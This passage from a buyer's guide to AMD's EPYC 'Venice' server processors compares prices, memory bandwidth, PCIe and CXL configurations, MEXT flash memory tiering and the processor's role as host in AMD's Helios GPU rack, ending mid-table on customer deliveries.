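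The server maker's limits for a particular case and room temperature take precedence over these figures. The rack's total power also matters. In a rack of twenty servers with two 9996s each, the processors are rated at 24 kW combined, more than many older server rooms can cool in one rack.

### List prices

AMD's list prices are per processor, for orders of 1,000. Large cloud companies negotiate their own prices, and most other buyers pay for the processor as part of a complete server. The list prices range from $700 to $14,904, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD drops an EPYC $15,000, 256-core beast*.

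| Model | Cores | List price | Price per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | 256 | $14,904 | $58 |
| 9966 | 192 | $14,079 | $73 |
| 9965 (Turin) | 192 | $11,988 | $62 |
| 9736 | 128 | $10,639 | $83 |
| 9736P | 128 | $9,989 | $78 |
| 9456 | 48 | $5,252 | $109 |

The 9996 costs 24 percent more than Turin's largest model and has 33 percent more cores. Within Venice, the 9966 is hard to justify on price because it lists for only $825 less than the 9996, even though it has 64 fewer cores and the same power rating. Its advantage is a 14 percent higher base clock, which matters to customers who pay for the speed of each virtual CPU or who pay for software by the core.

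Buyers who need only one socket can save $650 with the 9736P, which AMD lists with the same cores, cache and clock speeds as the 9736.

AMD had not finalized its prices as of September, according to TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026), so they could still change. But the 9996 has stayed at $14,904, both in the July endnotes and on AMD's specification page. DRAM is in short supply, as ServerNews noted in November, so the price of a complete server can rise even if the processor's price doesn't.

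### What is available in December 2026

AMD announced general availability of the SP7 models on 10 November. According to Gibson's report of the announcement, *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* (2026), all the leading server vendors are shipping systems with them. Some vendors may not have every model in stock, so a buyer should ask for a delivery date for the exact processor and memory.

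AMD doesn't plan to ship the SP8 models until the first half of 2027, although ServerNews described every model on the September price list as available to order. Chiappetta counted the even longer wait for the 9006X and Verano among the family's few drawbacks.

Cloud access is also limited. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's Azure HDv2 instances were in preview and Oracle's E7 instances were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026). A preview is a good way to test software on Venice before buying servers, but it calls for caution with important services.

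Supply could become tight. AMD expects the data-centre CPU market to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030, or more than 50 percent a year. AMD profits from this demand and may overestimate it, but if even half that growth happens, smaller buyers will compete with cloud providers for chips made on the same TSMC process.

AMD also has far more customers than it had for earlier generations. It took a record 46.2 percent of server CPU revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *AMD unveils EPYC 8005 'Sorano' server CPUs* (2026). That figure predates Venice, so it reflects sales of Turin and older models. AMD's share of processors sold would be smaller than its share of revenue if its chips cost more than average. The figure matters to a buyer mainly because it shows that EPYC is now a mainstream choice, which software and server vendors have good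 reason to support.

### Example: a cluster for 1,000 virtual machines

Suppose a company runs 1,000 virtual machines on two-socket servers. Each virtual machine has eight virtual CPUs, and each virtual CPU gets its own thread, so the company needs 8,000 threads. It also wants to keep all the virtual machines running if one server fails.

| Processor | Threads per server | Servers | Price of the processors | Combined power rating |
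|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9965 (Turin) | 768 | 12 | $287,712 | 12.0 kW |
| 9966 | 768 | 12 | $337,896 | 14.4 kW |
| 9996 | 1,024 | 9 | $268,272 | 10.8 kW |
| 9736 | 512 | 17 | $361,726 | 12.2 kW |
| 9956 | 1,024 | 9 | No list price | 7.2 kW |

The 9996 is the best choice here among the models with a price. Each one costs more than a 9965, but the company needs six fewer processors and three fewer cases, sets of network cards and support contracts. Total memory is about the same in every row because it depends on the virtual machines.

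The 9736 would need almost twice as many servers and isn't shipping yet. It could still make sense for a company whose racks can't cool 1,200 W of processors in one server. A server failure would also interrupt fewer virtual machines, about 59 with the 9736 compared with 111 with the 9996.

Licences for the virtualization software hardly change the result, even if the vendor charges per core, because twelve servers with the 9965 have the same total number of cores as nine with the 9996 (4,608). The 9996's cores are also faster.

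If the company shares each thread between several virtual CPUs, as many do for lightly used machines, it needs fewer servers in every row. The 9996 then loses some of its advantage, because a cluster of three or four very large servers has to keep a large part of its capacity free in case one fails.

### Example: a database with a licence per core

A second company runs a database that costs $7,000 per core, an assumed price in the range of large commercial products. The company estimates that it needs about 120 GHz in total, counting each core at its base clock. This measure is crude but works reasonably well for comparing models with the same core design.

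| Option | Cores | Total base clock | L3 cache | Licences | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 9376F | 32 | 122 GHz | 192 MB | $224,000 | First half of 2027 |
| Two 9176F | 32 | 125 GHz | 384 MB | $224,000 | First half of 2027 |
| One 9456 | 48 | 154 GHz | 256 MB | $336,000 | First half of 2027 |
| One 9586F | 64 | 240 GHz | 384 MB | $448,000 | Now |

The processor's price barely matters in this case, because AMD lists the 9456 at $5,252, less than 2 percent of what its licences would cost. The 9376F needs 16 fewer licences, which saves $112,000, so it would be the better buy even at several times the 9456's price.

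Two 9176Fs need the same number of licences as one 9376F and have twice as much cache. They suit a database that the company can split between the two sockets. Otherwise, slower access to the other processor's memory may cancel out the benefit of the extra cache.

The main difficulty is the date, because the smallest Venice processor the company can buy today has 64 cores, and licences for the extra 32 would cost $224,000. Some contracts let customers switch off cores and license only the rest, or license a single virtual machine. The company should get written confirmation that its contract allows one of these options before it orders a 9586F.

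The company could also buy a Turin processor, the 16-core 9175F, which has 512 MB of L3 cache, compared with 192 MB on its Venice successor, the 9176F. A Zen 6 core does about 20 percent more work per cycle by AMD's figures, but a database that makes good use of 32 MB of cache per core may lose much of that gain with 12 MB. The company should test both processors with its own queries before deciding to wait for SP8.

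## Configuring memory and I/O

The same Venice processor can have 1,638 GB/s of memory bandwidth or less than a third of that, depending on which memory modules the buyer installs and how many slots they fill. The modules may cost more than the processor because the chips they contain, called DRAM, are scarce in 2026.

### Bandwidth per socket and per core

Turin's maximum of 614 GB/s comes from twelve channels that each move eight bytes per transfer. The same calculation for Venice gives:

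- Venice (SP7) with MRDIMMs: 16 × 12,800 million × 8 bytes = 1,638 GB/s
- Venice (SP7) with RDIMMs: 16 × 8,000 million × 8 bytes = 1,024 GB/s

In July, AMD advertised 2.6 times Turin's bandwidth, which is the first result divided by Turin's 614 GB/s and rounded down. The endnote describes the memory only as DDR5 at 12,800 million transfers a second. RDIMMs are also DDR5, but they reach only 8,000 million, which limits the gain to 1.67 times.

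| Processor | Cores | Memory | GB/s per socket | GB/s per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | 256 | MRDIMM | 1,638 | 6.4 |
| 9996 | 256 | RDIMM | 1,024 | 4.0 |
| 9686F | 96 | MRDIMM | 1,638 | 17.1 |
| 9686F | 96 | RDIMM | 1,024 | 10.7 |
| 9746 (SP8) | 128 | RDIMM | 512 | 4.0 |
| 9965 (Turin) | 192 | RDIMM | 614 | 3.2 |

With RDIMMs, each core of the 9996 has 25 percent more memory bandwidth than a core of Turin's 9965. But by AMD's figures each core is also about a third faster, so it has slightly less bandwidth relative to its speed. The doubled L3 cache makes up for this in programs that reuse their data, but not in programs that read large amounts of data only once.

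SP8 has eight memory channels, so its total bandwidth with RDIMMs is lower than Turin's. MRDIMMs would raise it to 819 GB/s. A June 2025 leak in Wccftech's *AMD To Take Server IO To The Next-Level With SP7 & SP8* lists MRDIMMs for both sockets, but AMD advertises its bandwidth figures for SP7. Buyers should ask the server maker whether an SP8 machine supports MRDIMMs before counting on them.

### Which workloads notice

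AMD ran two scientific programs on Venice with each kind of memory module. According to StorageReview, switching from RDIMMs to MRDIMMs raised the score of the weather model WRF from 2.25 to 2.90 times an Intel baseline, a gain of 29 percent. The score of GROMACS, which simulates molecules, rose from 2.81 to 3.13, a gain of 11 percent.

The MRDIMMs supplied 60 percent more bandwidth, but neither WRF nor GROMACS could use all of it. In a simple model where only part of the running time shrinks in proportion to bandwidth, that part would be about 60 percent of the running time for WRF and 27 percent for GROMACS.

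Language models that run on the CPU also benefit. For the 8 GB model in the earlier example, the limit falls from 205 tokens per second to 128 with RDIMMs.

Many ordinary server programs need much less bandwidth. In AMD's July tests with RDIMMs, the 9996 did 1.62 times as much work as Turin's 9965 on the Redis database and 1.53 times as much on the FFmpeg video software. But AMD assumed MRDIMMs when it estimated 1.8 times Turin's performance on SPECrate, so a buyer with RDIMMs should expect somewhat less.

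According to StorageReview, Venice's UPP feature combines the power budgets of the processor and the memory modules. When a program mostly waits for memory, the modules can use power that the cores don't need.

### How an MRDIMM works

A rank is a set of memory chips that together supply the full width of a channel. An RDIMM can have two ranks, but only one of them can send data at a time. According to xpu.pub, the slow step is moving data in and out of the memory chips' storage cells. An MRDIMM gets around this by using both ranks at once.

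If a core needs two neighbouring 64-byte blocks, one in each rank, both ranks read at the same time. A buffer on the module collects the 128 bytes and sends them to the processor in alternating pieces, at twice the speed of either rank. Lenovo Press also gives a total of 128 bytes, compared with 64 for a regular DDR5 module.

When an MRDIMM runs the channel at 12,800 million transfers a second, each rank supplies only 6,400 million. That is slower than the fastest RDIMM, so an MRDIMM doesn't need faster memory chips. It also doesn't deliver the first byte sooner, so a program that follows a chain of addresses, one read at a time, gains little unless other programs keep the channels so busy that its reads have to queue.

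Intel's Xeon 6 already uses MRDIMMs at 8,800 million transfers a second. AMD supports the version standardized by JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, so several manufacturers should be able to supply compatible modules.

### Filling sixteen channels

The best configuration for SP7 is sixteen identical modules per processor, one in each channel. Gigabyte's *Solutions for AMD EPYC 9006 Series Server CPUs* gives the 1.6 TB/s figure specifically for MRDIMMs with one module per channel.

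The reason for using identical modules is interleaving. The processor spreads consecutive blocks of data over all the channels, so that a program reading through a large array uses all of them at once. This works only if the channels match. Lenovo Press' *Balanced Memory Configurations with 5th Generation AMD EPYC Processors* sets out the rules for Turin:

- Every channel in use has the same type and size of module.
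- Both processors in a server have the same set of modules.
- If the administrator divides a processor's memory into regions, each region has the same modules too.

These rules very likely apply to Venice, because interleaving works the same way. Venice has two I/O dies, so it makes sense to put the same number of memory modules on each side of the chip.

Empty memory channels reduce bandwidth almost in proportion to their number. In Lenovo Press' measurements, a Turin processor reached 52 percent of its full bandwidth with six of twelve modules, 69 percent with eight and 85 percent with ten. A Venice processor with eight RDIMMs would have at most 512 GB/s, less than a Turin with all twelve modules.

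Venice may not use twelve memory modules efficiently. Wccftech's leak lists interleaving over 1, 4, 8, 16 and 16 channels. The second 16 is clearly a mistake and could stand for 12. If Venice can't interleave over twelve channels, it would have to split them into a group of eight and a group of four, and data in the smaller group would arrive at a quarter of the full sixteen-channel rate.

Mixing module sizes has a similar effect. In an example from Lenovo Press, a Turin buyer combines two sizes to get exactly 576 GB per processor. The processor can interleave over all twelve channels only up to the capacity of the smaller modules, and the rest of the data sits on six channels. Bandwidth fell to 51 percent of the maximum for that data and to about three quarters on average. Twelve 64 GB modules would have provided 768 GB at full speed.

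To choose memory modules for a Venice server, a buyer can divide the capacity needed per processor by its sixteen memory channels and round up to the next module size. For example, 900 GB is about 56 GB per channel, which requires sixteen 64 GB modules. For 512 GB, sixteen 32 GB modules provide twice the bandwidth of eight 64 GB modules.

Buyers may also want to reuse memory modules from a Turin server. Even if the new board accepts them, twelve modules at 6,400 million transfers a second still supply only 614 GB/s, now shared among up to 256 cores.

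#### Maximum capacity

Turin supports two modules per channel, and AMD lists a maximum of 6 TB per processor, using 24 modules of 256 GB. The leaked SP7 specification allows one module per channel at full speed, and the launch reports mention two per channel only for SP8. Sixteen modules of 256 GB provide 4 TB on either Venice socket. With these modules, the 9996 has 16 GB per core, half as much as Turin's 192-core model.

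Larger modules could close the gap. The leak lists tall modules, which have room for more chips, and modules with stacked chips. Both usually cost more per gigabyte, and a tall module may not fit in a thin server.

### The memory bill

AMD's *Making Flash Work Like DRAM* calls DRAM "extremely expensive and scarce" but gives no prices. Prices vary with the supplier, the contract and the week of the order. The prices per gigabyte below are assumptions, which a buyer should replace with a current quote.

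The example is a server with two 9996 processors, which have a combined list price of $29,808. It has 2 TB of memory with 64 GB modules in all 32 slots, or 4 TB with 128 GB modules.

| Assumed price per GB | 2 TB of memory | Compared with the processors | 4 TB of memory | Compared with the processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20,480 | 0.7 times | $40,960 | 1.4 times |
| $15 | $30,720 | 1.0 times | $61,440 | 2.1 times |
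| $30 | $61,440 | 2.1 times | $122,880 | 4.1 times |

Two terabytes of memory cost as much as the processors when memory is priced at $14.55 per gigabyte, or $931 for a 64 GB module. Above that price, choosing the right amount of memory saves more than choosing a cheaper processor.

The 4 TB column fits the company with 1,000 virtual machines from the earlier example. With one server out of service, each of the other eight runs 125 virtual machines, which need 4,000 GB at 32 GB each.

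The same arithmetic shows how much extra a buyer should pay for MRDIMMs. Suppose the 2 TB server costs $75,500, with RDIMMs at $15 per gigabyte and $15,000 for everything besides processors and memory. If it runs only WRF, MRDIMMs make it 29 percent faster and are worth up to about $21,800 extra, or $680 per module on top of the $960 for an RDIMM. If it runs only GROMACS, they are worth about $270 extra per module, and for a web server they may be worth nothing extra.

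### MEXT: flash in place of DRAM

AMD also responded to the shortage by buying the startup MEXT, whose software moves rarely used data from DRAM to flash storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes over MEXT to address growing memory constraints*. Flash costs far less per gigabyte than DRAM but takes much longer to access.

Linux manages memory in pages, usually of 4 KB. MEXT tracks which pages a program uses and moves the idle ones to an NVMe drive, a fast flash drive that connects over PCIe. A prediction engine estimates which of those pages the program will need soon and copies them back to DRAM in advance. If the prediction is right, the data is already in DRAM when the program needs it; otherwise, the program has to wait for the drive.

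MEXT requires no changes to applications, but it needs a dedicated NVMe drive and two processor cores. The administrator also has to turn off swap, the operating system's own way of moving pages to a drive. According to AMD, MEXT helps most with memory-intensive programs that need more than 64 GB of DRAM.

#### The claim of 95 percent performance

In November 2026, AMD claimed 95 percent of normal performance with half the DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* describes Venice's support for MEXT as preliminary.

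The figure closely matches results that MEXT (2025) published before Venice was on sale. The company compared a system with only DRAM to one with half DRAM and half flash. It ran Redis and Memcached, which keep frequently requested data in memory, and the graph database Neo4j. The system with flash reached 94 to 96 percent of the DRAM-only system's performance. The tests ran in Amazon's cloud and on an AMD system.

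AMD may have repeated the test on newer hardware, but the MEXT results are the best available indication of what the claim is based on. They come from the seller and cover three programs that suit the method well. In a typical online shop, for example, a few popular products get most of the requests, so much of the database can sit in flash without a noticeable slowdown.

The predictions have to be very accurate. Suppose reading a page from flash takes 80 microseconds, 800 times as long as a read from main memory. A thread that keeps 95 percent of its speed can lose 53 milliseconds for each second of work, enough for about 660 flash reads. If the thread makes ten million memory reads a second, only about one in 15,000 can go to flash.

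#### Where MEXT would fail

Programs that read from random locations in a large data set would quickly exceed that limit. If half of the data is in flash and the next address is unpredictable, half of the reads go to the drive.

Correct predictions don't help when a program needs all of its data at a high rate. A weather model reads its whole data set at every time step, always in the same order. With 1 TB of data in DRAM, a Venice processor with RDIMMs can read it all in about a second. If half of the data is on a drive that reads 14 GB/s, reading that half takes 37 seconds.

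An average of 95 percent can also hide a few very slow requests. A customer whose request runs into several wrong predictions in a row waits much longer than usual, and a nightly backup that accesses every memory page could slow everyone down for a while. Before adopting MEXT, an operator should measure the slowest one percent of requests as well as total throughput.

The two cores it occupies hardly matter on a 256-core processor, but on a 16-core database server licensed at $7,000 per core, they tie up $14,000 of licences.

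#### What it could save

According to NAND Research's *MEXT*, the company claimed two to four times the usable memory and 50 percent lower infrastructure costs. Cutting costs by that much would require unusually expensive memory. In the $75,500 server above, memory is 41 percent of the price, so replacing half of it saves 20 percent and replacing three quarters saves 31 percent, before the cost of the drives and the software. With 4 TB at $30 per gigabyte, memory would be 73 percent of the price, and replacing three quarters of it would save 55 percent.

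MEXT makes the most sense for servers with a lot of idle data, such as hosts for lightly used virtual machines. When halving the DRAM, it is better to fit half-capacity modules in all sixteen channels, because removing every second module would also halve the bandwidth.

### PCIe 6

A PCIe 6 lane runs at 64 gigatransfers a second, which is 8 GB/s in each direction. GPUs and fast network cards usually use sixteen lanes, so they can transfer 128 GB/s in each direction at the same time, twice the 64 GB/s of PCIe 5. Real transfers are somewhat slower because part of each message is used for addresses and error correction.

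PCIe 5 uses two voltage levels, so each signal carries one bit. PCIe 6 uses four levels, so each signal carries two bits, which doubles the data rate without sending signals more often. The four levels are closer together and easier to confuse, so PCIe 6 needs the additional error correction and boards need careful wiring.

An 800-gigabit network card needs 100 GB/s in each direction, which is more than sixteen PCIe 5 lanes can carry but well within the limit of sixteen PCIe 6 lanes. A PCIe 5 card in a Venice server still runs at PCIe 5 speed. Among GPU workloads, models that don't fit in the GPU's own memory benefit most from PCIe 6, because the GPU has to keep fetching parts of them from the host.

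Venice also has two features that reduce the work of handling incoming data. Smart Data Cache Injection puts network packets directly into the processor's cache instead of sending them through main memory. SDXI copies data between memory locations without occupying a core. Both features, which StorageReview describes as quieter additions, become more useful as links get faster. If all the PCIe lanes of an SP7 processor received data at full speed, writing it to memory and reading it back would require 1,536 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which only MRDIMMs can supply.

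### How many lanes each socket has

Launch reports give different lane counts for SP7. StorageReview and Tom's Hardware give 128 lanes for single-processor servers and up to 160 for some two-processor servers. AMD's specification page for the 9996 lists 96 lanes, and xpu.pub also gives 96 for SP7 and 128 for SP8.

The figure of 128 is probably the total for two SP7 processors. An endnote to AMD's *World's Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic AI Era* gives 128 PCIe 6 lanes for a two-processor system. Wccftech's leak had the same numbers a year earlier, 96 lanes for one SP7 processor and 128 for two.

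The arithmetic supports this. Two SP7 processors with 96 lanes each have 192 in total, and 128 remain if the links between them use 32 lanes on each processor. The leak gives SP8 128 lanes for one processor and 192 for two, which also leaves 64 lanes for the links. The 160-lane figure for SP7 would then mean a narrower connection between the processors. StorageReview describes certain AI host platforms that trade link width for more available lanes in this way.

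| Platform | Lanes, one processor | Bandwidth each way | Lanes, two processors | Bandwidth each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin (PCIe 5) | 128 | 512 GB/s | 128 or 160 | 512 or 640 GB/s |
| Venice SP7 (PCIe 6) | 96 | 768 GB/s | 128, or 160 on some AI hosts | 1,024 or 1,280 GB/s |
| Venice SP8 (PCIe 6) | 128 | 1,024 GB/s | 192, according to the leak | 1,536 GB/s |

The figure of 128 lanes for a single SP8 processor is well supported, including by StorageReview's *Giga Computing Debuts Its First EPYC 9006 Servers*. The figure of 192 lanes for two processors is less certain, because StorageReview's launch report gives 128 for both single- and dual-processor servers. The leak also lists eight slower PCIe 4 lanes per processor, which are useful for boot drives and management chips.

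A single SP7 processor therefore has 1.5 times the total PCIe bandwidth of a Turin processor, but fewer lanes. The lower lane count can limit storage servers. For example, a server with 24 NVMe drives using four lanes each and one network card using 16 needs 112 lanes. One Turin or SP8 processor can connect all of these directly, but one SP7 processor needs a switch chip on the board to share lanes between drives.

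### CXL memory expansion

CXL (Compute Express Link) lets a processor use memory on an expansion device almost as if it were in the regular memory slots. The data travels over PCIe lanes, and the modules can go into drive bays, as Lenovo Press describes. The operating system usually treats CXL memory as a separate, slower region and keeps the most frequently used data in the regular modules.

A CXL device with eight PCIe 6 lanes can supply up to 64 GB/s, as much as one channel with an RDIMM. But each read takes longer, often about as long as a read from the other processor's memory. CXL therefore suits a database that has outgrown its memory slots better than a simulation that needs every read to be fast.

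Turin supports CXL 2.0 on 64 of its lanes, and AMD counts eight CXL cards of 256 GB towards the processor's maximum memory capacity. The same cards would raise a Venice processor's memory from 4 to 6 TB. If each card used eight lanes, an SP7 processor would have 32 lanes left for everything else, enough for two network cards but no GPUs, while an SP8 processor would have 64 left.

Venice supports CXL 3.1, which doubles the data rate and, according to Gigabyte, allows several servers to share memory. Suppose ten servers each need 1 TB most of the time and 2 TB at their peak, and no more than three peak at once. Without sharing, they need 20 TB in total. With 1 TB each and a shared pool of 3 TB, they need 13 TB, and at $15 per gigabyte the 7 TB saved would cost about $105,000. The pool also needs CXL switches, suitable memory devices and software that assigns the memory, and a failure in it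 could affect all ten servers. A buyer who plans to use a shared pool should ask the server maker for a tested combination, because CXL 3.1 support in the processor doesn't guarantee that the other parts work together.

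## Using Venice as the host processor in a Helios rack

A Helios rack has 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 Venice processors, one for every four GPUs. Each processor prepares data for its GPUs, schedules their work and stores data that doesn't fit in their memory. The processor is most likely a 96-core high-frequency model, although AMD's core count for the rack implies the 256-core chip.

### One compute tray

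The rack consists mainly of compute trays, which are liquid-cooled drawers weighing 77 kg each. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*, a tray contains:

- one 96-core Venice processor
- four MI455X GPUs
- 1 TB of main memory, in sixteen 64 GB MRDIMMs
- eight or twelve network cards, depending on whether the customer chooses two or three per GPU
- a Salina data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that connects the tray to users and storage
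- five slots for flash drives

An Infinity Fabric link connects the processor to each GPU. The link is coherent, meaning the processor and the GPU always read the same version of shared data. StorageReview gives the link's speed as 256 GB/s. This matches sixteen PCIe 6 lanes counting both directions, so a GPU can probably receive about 128 GB/s from the host.

If all four links run at full speed in both directions, they need 1,024 GB/s of memory bandwidth. RDIMMs could in theory supply exactly that much, but this would leave nothing for the processor's own work. The tray's MRDIMMs supply 1,638 GB/s.

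The main network cards connect to the GPUs instead of the processor. Connecting twelve sixteen-lane cards to the processor would take 192 lanes, twice as many as one SP7 processor has. Connecting them to the GPUs also lets GPUs in different racks exchange data without sending it through the host's memory.

### The full rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays and six switch trays that connect all 72 GPUs to each other. The table multiplies the contents of one compute tray by 18.

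| | One tray | Full rack |
|---|---|---|
| MI455X GPUs | 4 | 72 |
| Venice processors | 1 | 18 |
| CPU cores with the 96-core model | 96 | 1,728 |
| CPU cores with the 256-core model | 256 | 4,608 |
| GPU memory | 1.7 TB | 31 TB |
| Main memory | 1 TB | 18 TB |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 93 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s |
| Peak speed at FP4 | 0.16 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops |

The 2.9 exaflops are a theoretical peak for FP4, a format with only four bits per number. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. At FP8, with eight bits per number, the peak is 1.4 exaflops.

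Each GPU can send 1.8 TB/s to the other GPUs in the rack, about 14 times as much as it can receive from its host. Software therefore runs best when it keeps frequently used data in GPU memory and the rest on the host.

A Helios rack is 120 cm wide, twice the usual width, and weighs almost 3.2 tonnes. According to ServeTheHome, it needs 385 litres of coolant per minute to remove up to 245 kW of heat. If the coolant is water, it warms by about 9 °C. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price at $5 to $5.5 million. Eighteen of the most expensive Venice processors would cost $268,272 at list price, or about 5 percent of the rack's price.

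### What the host does during training

Suppose a company trains a model on pictures and their captions. For each batch of examples, the work proceeds as follows:

1. The host reads compressed files from storage through the DPU.
2. Its cores decode the pictures, turn the captions into tokens and arrange everything into a batch.
3. The host copies the batch to the GPUs.
4. It launches the GPU programs, called kernels, that run the model and calculate how to adjust its weights.
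5. The GPUs exchange their results directly over the network. The host sets up these transfers but doesn't carry the data.
6. While the GPUs work, the host prepares the next batch.

The host also helps save checkpoints, copies of the model's state that let training resume after a failure. If each of the four GPUs has 100 GB to save, the host can copy all 400 GB into main memory in about 0.8 seconds. Training can then continue while the host writes the checkpoint to storage, which takes at least eight seconds over a 400-gigabit network connection. Without enough main memory, the GPUs might have to wait for the write to finish.

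### What the host does during inference

When a trained model answers users, the host has less data to prepare but has to respond more often:

1. It receives a request and turns the text into tokens.
2. It decides which requests the GPUs will process together and assigns memory to each.
3. It launches a step, in which the GPUs usually produce one new token for every request in the group.
4. It turns the new tokens into text, sends them to the users and removes finished requests.
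5. It starts the next step, often within a few hundredths of a second.

The host can also store key-value caches, which hold the intermediate results a language model saves for each token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation, this cache can grow to many gigabytes. While an agent waits for a database search, the host can move the agent's cache to main memory and free GPU memory for another request. Moving a 20 GB cache back to the GPU takes 0.16 seconds at 128 GB/s, compared with 0.31 seconds over PCIe 5.

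The standard tray has less main memory than GPU memory, which limits how many caches it can store. If the operating system and other software use 200 GB, about 800 GB remains, enough for forty caches of this size. An operator with many long, idle conversations may want larger memory modules or a separate storage system for caches.

### How a slow host leaves GPUs idle

How much a slow host costs depends on whether its work overlaps with that of the GPUs.

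The host usually prepares the next batch of training data while the GPUs process the current one. If the GPUs need 200 milliseconds for a batch and the host needs 250 to prepare the next, the GPUs are idle for 50 of every 250 milliseconds, or 20 percent of the time. Once the host needs less than 200 milliseconds, making it faster doesn't speed up training. More cores can shorten the preparation, because each can decode different pictures. The operator can also prepare the data on other servers.

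A delay in one tray can slow the whole rack. When the GPUs have to combine their results after each batch, 71 of them may wait for the one whose data is late.

Scheduling is harder to speed up with more cores because much of it has to happen in order. Suppose an inference step takes 10 milliseconds on the GPUs, and the host then needs 2 milliseconds before it can start the next one. The GPUs would be idle 17 percent of the time, which is equivalent to wasting 12 GPUs in a full rack.

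With cores that run a quarter faster, the host needs 1.6 milliseconds and the rack produces 3.4 percent more tokens. On a $5.25 million rack, that is worth about $180,000, or $10,000 per host processor. Some inference software schedules the next step while the current one is still running, which makes the gain smaller.

Launching kernels can cause a similar delay. If the host needs 5 microseconds to launch each kernel and the GPU finishes it in 3, the GPU is idle 40 percent of the time. Software can avoid most of this idle time by recording a sequence of kernels and launching them all with one command, but this works best when the sequence stays the same.

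### AMD's offload test

AMD's most detailed evidence for Venice as a GPU host comes from a test that didn't use a Venice processor. According to an endnote in its July keynote slides, AMD ran the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B on one Nvidia B200 GPU and kept part of the model's weights in the host's memory. The server had two 64-core Turin processors (EPYC 9575F) and a PCIe 5 link to the GPU. AMD also tested a server with Intel's Xeon 6960P.

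Each request had 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. AMD turned SMT off and reported the median of three runs.

| Weights in host memory | Turin host, tokens per second | Intel host, tokens per second | Time per token, Turin host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 GB | 148.4 | Not given | 6.7 ms |
| 9 GB | 114.8 | 104.9 | 8.7 ms |
| 12 GB | 93.8 | 82.3 | 10.7 ms |
| 20 GB | 61.7 | Not given | 16.2 ms |

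Moving 20 GB instead of 6 GB to the host cut the speed by 58 percent. The PCIe link ran at 89 to 95 percent of its maximum, while the host used less than 10 percent of its memory bandwidth. The link was therefore the bottleneck, and faster host memory would hardly have helped.

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the GPU doesn't need all the weights every time. This helps explain speeds that look too high for a link that takes almost a tenth of a second to copy 6 GB. The GPU may also have processed several requests together, but AMD doesn't give the number.

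#### The projection for Venice

AMD projects that a 96-core Venice host would be 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast because PCIe 6 doubles the speed of the link, but it did not measure this. The range comes from the link's utilization. If transfers take 89 percent of the time and become twice as fast, the speedup is 1 / (0.11 + 0.445), or 1.8 times. If they take 95 percent of the time, it is 1.9 times.

The gain could be smaller than AMD estimates. In the measurements, the time per token rises almost linearly with the amount of data in host memory: it is a fixed 2.6 milliseconds plus about 0.68 milliseconds per gigabyte. If a faster link halves only the part that grows with host memory, tokens are generated 1.4 times as fast with 6 GB there and 1.7 times as fast with 20 GB. AMD's higher estimate is right if the link was also busy during the fixed 2.6 milliseconds, but the endnote doesn't make clear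 whether it was.

AMD is more cautious in its main slide than in the endnote. The slide appears to show Venice at 1.6 times Turin's speed and Intel's processor at 0.9 times Turin's speed. The advertised "1.8x" is the ratio between Venice and Intel. The slide also refers to "frontier models", but Qwen3-30B-A3B is a small model that would have fit entirely in the B200's roughly 180 GB of memory.

The test is useful to someone whose model is slightly too large for the available GPUs. It is less relevant to Helios, where each GPU has 432 GB and can also use the memory of 71 others. A trillion-parameter model at FP4 needs about 500 GB for its weights, less than 2 percent of the rack's GPU memory. In Helios, the faster host link will probably matter more for key-value caches and checkpoints.

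Nvidia's competing rack has a much faster host link. According to StorageReview, each Vera processor connects to two Rubin GPUs with a total bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s. If the GPUs share it equally, each gets 900 GB/s, 3.5 times the speed of the link in Helios. AMD partly makes up for this with 50 percent more memory on each GPU, which reduces the need to fetch data from the host.

### Which Venice model is in Helios

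AMD has published conflicting information about the host processor. According to ServeTheHome, AMD gave a total of 4,608 CPU cores per rack at CES, which works out to 256 cores in each of the 18 processors. The July keynote slides give the total as 4,600. AMD's Helios brochure lists "up to 256 cores", and Mujtaba's July report gives the same number.

But the same July slides recommend a high-frequency version of Venice for GPU servers, and AMD's specification for the rack doesn't give a model or core count. ServeTheHome lists 96 cores per tray in its descriptions of both the single tray and the full rack.

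The 96-core processor is more likely. ServeTheHome's account is specific and agrees with AMD's advice for GPU hosts, while the 4,600-core figure may be left over from January, before AMD announced individual models. AMD also used a 96-core, 5 GHz Venice as the host in its offload projection. That description matches the EPYC 9686F, though the 9G76 is also possible because it has the same number of cores and a slightly lower maximum clock.

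| | EPYC 9686F | EPYC 9996 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores per GPU | 24 | 64 |
| Maximum clock speed in July | 5.0 GHz | 4.1 GHz |
| Main memory per core, with 1 TB | 10.7 GB | 4 GB |
| Power rating of 18 processors | 9.0 kW | 10.8 kW |

The main reason to choose the 9686F is its faster cores, which shorten the scheduling and launch delays that extra cores can't remove. The 1.8 kW of power saved is a minor consideration because it is less than 1 percent of what the rack can use.

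The 9996 would suit an operator who wants to decode large amounts of video or run thousands of agent sandboxes in the same tray as the GPUs. Most operators can do this work on separate CPU servers, which are easier to expand. Large customers may still order Helios with different processors, so a buyer should ask for the exact model number in the quote.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary server with eight GPUs. Two 9686Fs provide 24 cores per GPU, as in Helios, and two 64-core 9586Fs provide 16. Eight 16-lane GPUs use all 128 lanes of a standard two-processor SP7 server, so the buyer also needs to check how the board connects the network cards and drives. It may have PCIe switches or use the 160-lane configuration.

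### Deliveries and customers

Helios is in production. Su gave the latest detailed account on a call with analysts on 3 November. Kovar reports that she said AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter and that five large customers had brought their first racks online.

| Customer | Plan | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
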